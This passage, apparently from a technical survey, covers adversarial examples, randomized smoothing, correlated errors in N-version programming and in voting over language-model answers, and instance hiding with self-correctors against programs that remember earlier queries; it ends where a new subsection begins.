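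If an input consists of n independent parts, such as random bits, an attacker can usually cause an error by changing on the order of √n of them. In the 10,000-bit example, √n is 100, and the attacker needs to change at most 233 bits for 99% of strings.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a result that applies even to a perfect classifier, because they count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example. Their images are points in a cube where each of the n numbers lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube. U is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if they crowd together. With probability at least

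1 − U · exp(−πt²) / (2πt),

a random image from the class is either mislabeled or within distance t of a point with another label. The formula includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who found a typo in the published exponent.

If a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and at least 93% of its images are mislabeled or within distance 1 of a point with a different label. For comparison, the cube's diagonal is about 55 when each image has 3,072 numbers. However, a nearby point with a different label isn't necessarily an error, because the true label may have changed too. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues is more relevant to a corrector's user because it concerns actual errors.

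Both theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed, and real images are far from evenly spread. Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so U can be very large and the bound can become useless. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The number of pixels grows by a factor of b², but the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image. Adding pixels therefore doesn't by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid.

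### Measuring concentration in real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) followed up in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by testing whether real images are concentrated enough to explain the attacks. They searched for an error set that contained a given share of the images but had as few other images nearby as possible. For CIFAR-10, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors.

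The best error set found contained 14.2% of the test images. Adding every image that an attacker could move into the set by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 raised the share to 29.2%. A robustly trained network with a similar error rate, 12.7%, failed on 53.0% of images under attack. Concentration therefore can't explain the whole failure rate. The gap was much smaller for MNIST, where the error set grew to 8.3% and a real network failed on 10.7% of images under attack.

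The contrast on CIFAR-10 was even greater for changes measured by their overall length. An error set containing 5.1% of the images grew to only 5.8% when expanded to include every image within 0.49 of an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. However, they found only error sets, not networks that make those errors, and such networks may be hard or impossible to train.

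These measurements don't conflict with Ford and colleagues' results, because the measurements concern natural images, while the Gaussian inequality applies to noisy copies of an image, whose distribution is known exactly.

More recent evidence also suggests that the theorems don't fully explain adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three collections of images, each at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. In separate measurements at lower resolutions, they found that each class's share of the cube shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With volumes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero and so guarantees nothing. The volume estimates are rough because most of the images used were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of far fewer originals.

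The attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per number that an attacker needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. From the lowest resolution to the highest, it fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. The total length of the change did not fall, and for the food photographs it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. But those images had 39 times as many numbers, so the change was much smaller relative to the image. The study does not establish whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

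### When nearby errors harm a corrector

Nearby errors don't harm the classical corrector, because each of its queries, taken alone, is independent of x. In the 10,000-bit example, 99% of strings are within 233 changes of an error, but each query has only a 1% chance of hitting an error. A trial therefore fails at most 2% of the time for any x, even one that an attacker has moved into the error set.

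A corrector that queries only near x is more vulnerable, because the error rate on its queries depends on x. Suppose the corrector queries noisy copies of x, and the errors form a half-space that contains 1% of those copies. As an attacker moves x straight towards the boundary, the share of wrong answers rises to 9% after σ, 37% after 2σ and 50% after 2.33σ, where a vote between two labels is no better than chance.

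A local corrector can therefore resist only limited changes to x. For a vote over noisy copies, the user can calculate from P's answers how far x can change without changing the result of the vote.

### Randomized smoothing

A user can label a photograph by taking a vote over noisy copies of it, a method called *randomized smoothing*, although nobody has found a way to recover the label from those of unrelated photographs. A little noise usually doesn't change what a picture shows, so the method relies on the approximate identity f(x + η) = f(x), where η is Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier's answer, g(x), is the label that P is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x.

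Earlier work had proved that smoothing resists small changes, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit for Gaussian noise. Their procedure estimates g(x) by sampling:

1. Run P on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label, A.
2. Run P on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the true share of copies that P labels A. The bound is valid with probability 99.9%.
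4. If p is above 1/2, return A with a *certified radius* of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

No change to x smaller than the certified radius can alter g's answer, except for that 0.1% chance of a bad estimate. If p is 99%, the radius is 2.33σ, the same distance as in the half-space example.

The proof looks for the program that would lose votes fastest as x moves. Consider all two-label programs that give the label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and suppose an attacker moves x by δ. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that the worst program has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For this program, the share of copies labeled A falls to

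Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the length of the move. This share is above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other program keeps at least as many votes for A.

With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the share of any other label. The sampling procedure uses 1 − p for q, which gives the two-label formula. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly.

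When P is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of x, at least half of those copies are therefore within 2.33σ of one of P's errors, but an attacker has to move x itself by at least 2.33σ to change the vote.

The vote can be right even if P is wrong everywhere close to x. When x consists of 3,072 numbers, nearly all noisy copies land between 53σ and 58σ from it. If P were wrong at x and at every point within 50σ of it, but right farther out, the vote would still almost certainly be right.

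### Keeping the noisy copies familiar to the network

Smoothing gives the network inputs that are unlike ordinary photographs, which is also the problem with a classical corrector's uniform queries. Cohen and colleagues point out that natural and noisy images have almost no overlap at moderate noise levels, so they train the network on noisy images as well.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead removes the noise before classification, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The user can then keep an existing classifier that was never trained on noisy images. The certificate still applies because it holds for any P, and the noise remover becomes part of P. For ImageNet, the system used a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean photographs.

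The cleaned images still differ from natural ones. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace this to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, which can leave a cleaned image far from the original. They searched for noise that made these errors most harmful and trained the classifier on the results. The classifier then had higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

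### How many images can be certified

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images for which the vote is right and the certified radius is at least that large. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported the following results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
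| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii cover only small changes. A change of length 1.0 could alter one number in the image by its full range of 255, or 1,000 numbers by 8 each.

The table also shows the drawback of using more noise, which increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses a noise level for each image. A second smoothed network makes the choice, and the certificate extends only as far as that choice is guaranteed to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, relative to earlier methods that also adapted the noise. It needed about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

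*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for a method from 2020. These figures are much higher than those in the table but aren't comparable with them, because the sum of the changes is never less than their overall length, so the same radius covers fewer changes. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each image. This is nearly ten times faster than sampling, but the certificates depend on how good the approximation is, whereas Cohen and colleagues' sampled certificates hold for any P.

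Certifying a large radius takes many samples because it requires strong evidence that P is almost always consistent. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 copies can certify a radius of only 1.5σ with 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies can certify about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, and proposes training another network to predict the result of the vote.

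Voting takes much less computation without a certificate. With 100 noisy copies and noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and classified 65% of the images correctly. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close, but on only 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also exploit the abstention rule by moving x almost as far as the certified radius, which may leave the correct label with only just over half of the votes and force the classifier to abstain.

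### Errors that fill a whole neighborhood

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. Suppose P labels 99% of the noisy copies of a husky photograph "wolf". The vote returns "wolf" with a certified radius of 2.33σ, and drawing more copies does not correct the mistake. Voting failed in the same way when the base-10 GCD network gave the same wrong answer to every Euclidean rewriting of a pair. A supplier who plants errors could deliberately make P give the same wrong answer on most noisy copies of an input.

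This kind of failure is common even without an attacker. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the smoothed classifier failed to give the right label for a third of the images at a noise level of 0.25, and for more than half at 1.0. Some of these failures may be abstentions, which also leave the user without the right answer.

Voting over noisy copies corrects none of a classifier's errors when the boundary between two labels is flat. Cohen and colleagues prove that if P is a linear classifier with two labels, the smoothed classifier is identical to P. When x is on the wrong side of the boundary, so are more than half of its noisy copies. Voting helps when the errors near x are in small pockets, so that correct answers outnumber them. The boundaries that Ford and colleagues examined often resembled flat ones, which suggests that much of a smoothed network's robustness comes from the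 original network's accuracy on noisy inputs.

Voting can even make unreliable predictions less accurate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a method that starts from one noisy copy, removes the noise several times with different random choices, and takes a vote among the resulting labels. On ImageNet, going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. Voting makes the most common label more likely to win, which helps when that label is right. But if the right label is in the minority, a single random prediction is more likely to produce it than a vote.

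More noise might move some queries outside a large block of errors, but it would destroy the information in the photograph. Unlike the linear corrector, randomized smoothing has no second query to cancel the effect of the randomness, so each noisy copy must stay recognizable on its own.

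## Correlated failures across repeated samples and across models

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over altered copies of an input. A more common method is to ask a language model the same question many times, or ask several models, and take the most common answer. Repeating the question can help because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may differ.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a single answer to question x is wrong. The model's error rate is the average of θ(x) over the questions. This average doesn't distinguish questions the model sometimes gets wrong from questions it always gets wrong.

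### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%. The first model's chance of error, θ(x), is 20% on every question. A majority vote over 11 answers is wrong only if at least six are wrong, which happens about 1.2% of the time. The second model is always right on four fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting changes none of its answers, so its error rate stays at 20%.

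For questions with two possible answers, majority voting lowers accuracy when θ is below one half and raises it when θ is above. With 11 samples, 40% becomes 25% and 60% becomes 75%. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 6% of the votes on average.

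A random self-reduction doesn't depend on θ(x), because its queries are random inputs. If θ averages 20% over those queries, the union bound limits the failure rate of a two-query trial to 40%. A vote over 691 trials then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, even on a question that the second model always gets wrong. For the first model, a direct vote gives the same guarantee with 77 answers instead of 1,382 queries. But most questions that people ask language models have no known reduction, so a user who votes must rely on θ(x) being low.

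A user with an answer key can tell the two models apart by asking every question twice. Both answers are wrong 4% of the time for the first model and 20% of the time for the second. In general, the probability that both answers are wrong is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of θ.

### N-version programming

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently and rarely, the vote is far more reliable than any one of them.

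Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how much depends on independence. In their model, θ(x) is the share of a population of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If a user draws N versions at random, with N odd, the probability that a majority fails on x is

Σ C(N, j) · θ(x)ʲ · (1 − θ(x))ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where j runs from (N + 1)/2 to N and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j versions out of N. The system's failure rate is the average of this sum over the inputs.

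Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions fail independently only if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their programmers never communicate. A low θ doesn't guarantee independence either. In one of their examples, θ is zero on about 99% of inputs and never above 10% on the rest, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A vote of five versions reduces that rate about a hundredfold, whereas a calculation that assumes independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

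As N grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs where θ is above one half, plus half the share where it is exactly one half. Adding versions can therefore make the vote less reliable. In another of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions, because adding more increases failures on inputs with high θ by more than it reduces them on the others. Voting helps on average if θ is at most one half on every input, but an average failure rate below one half does not guarantee that it helps.

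Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

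The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given their failure rates, if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single application and didn't show that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's proponents disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

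### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a run of one million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

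Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. But the smallest circle that contains three points doesn't always pass through all of them, and for a long, flat triangle it can be much smaller than the circle that does. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three programming languages.

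Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible committees of three programs, the mean number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of the committees never failed. But much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which accounted for 218 of the 387 mean failures. Voting was less effective against shared failures. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, θ would be 37.5%, and a random committee of three would still be wrong 31% of the time. A vote of all 48 programs would make no mistakes in this test, because 27 of them never failed.

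A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It used 12 models to write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

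### Asking several models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

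Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in earlier work on N-version programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

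Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. A vote fails whatever the reason for the agreement, but the reason matters to someone looking for models with different weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question, and compared each of the 703 pairs' tendency to agree on wrong answers with that of the other 36 models on the same questions.

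They also tried to predict which pairs would share failures. They gave the models 100 open-ended writing prompts and used a file compressor to measure how similar two models' texts were, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar. It hardly varied when the pairs were sorted by similarity of meaning instead. A user could therefore choose a better committee of models by comparing writing samples, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

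When models make the same errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

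On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not show which one. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so a majority would have been right on roughly 98% of the questions if their errors had been independent.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. But the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who would otherwise choose a model at random.

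All 15 models missed the same five questions. On two of these, the correct option was something like "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a more specific one. Another question was about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. For these 15 models, θ(x) is 1 on all five questions, so drawing a larger committee from them or counting their votes differently would not produce the right answer.

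### Asking one model repeatedly

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests whether getting the same answer repeatedly from a model is good evidence that the answer is right. It uses 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

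The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on the science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its 50 answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On such questions, θ is probably about 80% or higher, so more samples would not correct the majority answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in only 62% of the cases where Ding compared the two models, and when it did, its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

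Across all the models and tests, agreement was a positive but weak sign that the majority was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate.

Many of the errors also recurred when different students wrote the prompts. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who asked, although only two or three students asked each question on average. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would exaggerate the problem. Ding's main data don't include models trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% figure may not apply to them.

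Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. If the options stay in one order, fifty answers to a question can therefore share an error caused by that order. Shuffling the options between samples, like rewording a question, could expose such an error, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about the science.

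Asking a second company's model only partly protected against errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as often as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which is too few questions to rule out coincidence.

### Separating consistent errors from variable ones

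How much repeated sampling helps depends on how much of a model's error varies from one answer to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this with an adapted version of a standard statistical method, which divides the error into *bias*, the error of the model's average or most common answer, and *variance*, how far individual answers stray from it. Variance as a share of the total error is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its errors are inconsistent. A model can have a lower error rate than another but a higher share of variance, which would make it easier to improve by voting.

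*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. A baseline version of Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set when it had answered wrongly on the first as when it had answered correctly. This ratio would be 1 if the errors were independent. For other models, it ranged from 3.0 for Mistral to 6.8 for GPT-5.5. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs.

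The ratios alone don't establish this. Suppose θ is 40% on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest. The chance of a wrong answer is then 40% after a wrong answer but only 2.5% after a right one, because the question was probably easy. The ratio is 16, higher than any in *MortarBench*, but a large enough vote would correct every error. A high ratio shows that some questions are harder than others, but not whether the right answer is still the most common one on the hard questions, which is what voting depends on.

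*Latent Coherence* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in models' probability estimates. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event A must equal the chance that A happens with B plus the chance that it happens without B. If a model estimates these two chances at 10% and 30% but puts the chance of A at 50%, its estimates are inconsistent by 10 percentage points. To find out whether such a gap is only noise, the study asks for some of the estimates in three different wordings:

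1. For each item, calculate the gap under each wording.
2. Use the spread of the three gaps to estimate the variance σ² that comes from the wording.
3. Average the three gaps, and subtract σ²/3 from the variance of these averages across items, since that much noise remains in an average of three.

The remaining inconsistency is the part that rewording doesn't remove. A model whose gaps are only noise scores about zero. The method doesn't require an answer key, but it can miss a model whose estimates are perfectly consistent but all wrong.

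### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well if the right answer is the most common one every time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier attempts to have a language model write out the whole solution failed after at most a few hundred moves.

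Meyerson and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a correct general strategy. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If θ is the chance of a wrong answer and all the wrong answers are the same, a lead of k votes selects the right one with probability

(1 − θ)ᵏ / ((1 − θ)ᵏ + θᵏ).

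If θ were one in a thousand at every step, a single attempt would make about 1,000 mistakes. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake would be about one in a billion per step and 0.1% over the whole puzzle. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This calculation depends on θ being nearly constant. If 1,000 of the steps had a θ of 10%, the average error rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but the vote would get one or two of those steps wrong on average, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step failed both times. A sample of that size could easily miss a few unusually hard steps.

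The full run did contain some correlated errors. With a generous limit on reply length, the first two answers were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded long or badly formatted replies and sampled again, which removed some of the shared errors.

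One step needed 18 rounds of sampling before any answer led by three votes. The right answer won, but if the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one at that step, requiring a larger lead would have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

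## Hiding the real input from the model

Repeated sampling gives a model the same question every time, so an error tied to that question can recur in every vote. If the queries instead reveal nothing about which input the user cares about, the model can't err selectively on that input, and an error rate measured on test inputs also applies to the real one. This holds regardless of which queries the model gets wrong.

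### Instance hiding

Cryptographers were already studying such queries in 1987, for a different reason. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, presented that year and published in full in 1989, Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian consider two players. A wants to know f(x) but lacks the power to compute it. B can compute f and will return f(y) for any y, but A doesn't want B to learn x. The problem is *encryptable* if A can turn x into some y, get f(y) from B and work out f(x), while B cannot infer x from y. *Instance hiding* is the general name for this kind of querying, in which A may ask several questions and B may learn only the length of x.

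The discrete logarithm is encryptable by its single-query reduction, and group products by the masking described earlier.

In instance hiding, A trusts B to answer correctly but doesn't want B to learn x. Self-correction deals with a program whose answers may be wrong, and it doesn't matter if the program's supplier knows x. The same queries work for both because a query with the same distribution for every x carries no information about x, and its chance of hitting an error doesn't depend on x.

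Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's main result, as summarized in *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles (Extended Abstract)* (1990), was that no efficient player can compute an NP-hard function f by querying one *oracle* (the player B) while hiding everything about the input x except its size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues note in *Locally Random Reductions* (1997) that this holds for any number of rounds. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's barrier for random self-reductions mostly covers queries chosen in advance, but it applies even when each query only has to hide x when taken alone, which is a weaker secrecy requirement.

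Ronald Rivest suggested using several oracles that cannot communicate. Each may learn only the length of x, although together they might reconstruct x. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved in 1990 that n + 1 oracles are enough for every yes-or-no function of n bits. In modern terms, A extends f to a polynomial, picks a random line through x, and sends one point on the line to each oracle. The oracles may agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as A keeps them apart while they answer. The 1997 paper treats products of several input bits as new variables, which reduces the number of oracles by a factor proportional to log n.

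This theorem doesn't provide a corrector for every function, because the oracles have to compute the polynomial extension of f, not f itself.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow mention reductions that hide less, which may leak some chosen function L(x) to each oracle instead of only the input's length. If P is wrong on every input with a particular value of L, such a reduction cannot correct it. The Euclidean rewriting of a GCD problem leaks the GCD, which determined whether Charton's base-10 network was right.

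### What two queries reveal together

The linear corrector's queries, x + r and r, hide x from two separate oracles, but not from a single program that stores the first query and then receives the second.

Someone could use this to write a program that multiplies by 7 modulo 101 and defeats the corrector at x = 20. The program stores the previous query and subtracts the current one from it. If the difference is 20, the program adds 1 to the correct answer. Otherwise it answers correctly.

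With r = 33, the corrector queries 53 and then 33. The program returns 68, which is right, and then 30 instead of 29. The corrector subtracts and gets 38, but f(20) is 39. This happens for almost every r, so about 99% of the votes are for 38. Sending r first doesn't help, because the program could also check for a difference of −20 between the queries.

A test on independent random inputs would miss the problem. Two successive queries in such a test would differ by 20 only once in 101 times, so the measured error rate would be about 1%, far below the 25% limit for a two-query corrector. With a modulus of ten billion, the test would almost never find an error.

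The classical guarantee doesn't cover this program because the program's error set isn't fixed. After the corrector queries 53, the program's only error is at 33, which is the corrector's next query.

The user can make more queries so that several of them together reveal nothing about x. Beaver and colleagues replace the random line through x with a random curve of degree t. For a polynomial f of degree d, the corrector needs dt + 1 queries, and any t of them are jointly uniform and independent of x.

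For multiplication by 7 modulo 101, d is 1, so hiding x from any two queries takes three:

1. Draw two random coefficients, say 11 and 3, and form the curve p(z) = 20 + 11z + 3z².
2. Query P at p(1) = 34, p(2) = 54 and p(3) = 80. The correct answers are 36, 75 and 55.
3. Compute 3 × 36 − 3 × 75 + 55 = −62, which is 39 modulo 101.

Any two of the numbers 34, 54 and 80 could have come from any x, but all three determine that x = 3 × 34 − 3 × 54 + 80 = 20. This scheme is therefore useful when the user has three copies of a program and suspects that two of them share their records. It doesn't protect against one program that receives and stores all three queries.

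The extra queries also lower the error rate the corrector can tolerate. For a polynomial of degree 10, ensuring that no five queries together reveal x takes 51 queries instead of 11, and the limit for plain interpolation falls from about 4.5% to just under 1%.

### Programs that remember earlier queries

A program can have memory without being malicious. *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* (Kilian and Rubinfeld, 1992) gives the examples of hardware faults that develop over time and software in which one input has side effects on later answers. Programs whose answers depend on earlier queries are called *adaptive*. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) had already extended program checking to them.

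The simplest remedy is to erase the program's memory after every query, for example by starting a new session. Each answer then depends only on the current query, so the program acts like a fixed function and the classical proof applies again.

This remedy has a counterpart in the theory of *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a statement is true. Kilian and Rubinfeld recall that three arrangements let a verifier check the same set of statements:

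- Several provers answer without communicating.
- One prover must fix all its answers in advance.
- One prover loses its memory after each question.

They then consider a prover that keeps s bits because the erasure is incomplete. Such a prover amounts to 2ˢ fixed functions, one for each possible content of its memory, and each question can switch it from one function to another.

This view gives a bound on how often a self-corrector's trials fail. If each of the 2ˢ functions is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, then at most a share 2ˢε of inputs is wrong for at least one content of the memory. A uniform query hits one of these inputs with probability at most 2ˢε, whatever the memory contains, so a trial with k queries fails with probability at most k2ˢε. If the program keeps three bits and ε is 1%, a two-query trial fails at most 16% of the time, and a vote over repeated trials still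 works.

The program that fails at 20 shows why the amount of memory matters. It stores one of 101 numbers, which takes about seven bits. Each number produces only one error, but the errors for all 101 together cover the whole domain, so the bound gives no protection.

For interactive protocols in general, Kilian and Rubinfeld prove that keeping s bits through each of t erasures raises a prover's chance of cheating successfully by at most a factor of 2ˢᵗ. A prover with no memory could guess the missing bits at random after each erasure, and all its guesses would be correct with probability 2⁻ˢᵗ. With ten bits and five erasures, the factor is about 10¹⁵. To keep the chance of successful cheating below one in a million, the verifier would have to start with a protocol whose error is below about one in 10²¹.

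#### Asking again

A user who cannot erase the memory can repeat earlier questions. In Kilian and Rubinfeld's protocol, the verifier first asks m questions and then makes 3m random repeats, rejecting if any answer has changed. The method works in three steps:

1. The verifier starts from a protocol with such a low error rate that, with probability at least 5/6, none of the prover's 2ˢ fixed functions could make it accept a false statement.
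2. If the prover nevertheless gets a false statement accepted in the first round of questions, its answers must differ from each fixed function in at least one place.
3. Whichever function the prover is using when the verifier repeats a question, there is therefore at least a 1/m chance of a contradiction. After 3m repeats, the chance of missing every contradiction is at most e⁻³, or about 5%.

The multiplication program would probably fail such a test. It returned 30 for input 33 because the previous query was 53, and it would return 29 after almost any other query.

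The method assumes that an honest program always gives the same answer to the same question. Kilian and Rubinfeld point out that the verifier could wrongly reject an honest program that uses randomness. A language model that samples its words would often fail for this reason, so the user would have to turn off sampling or compare the frequencies of its answers.

#### Using separate copies

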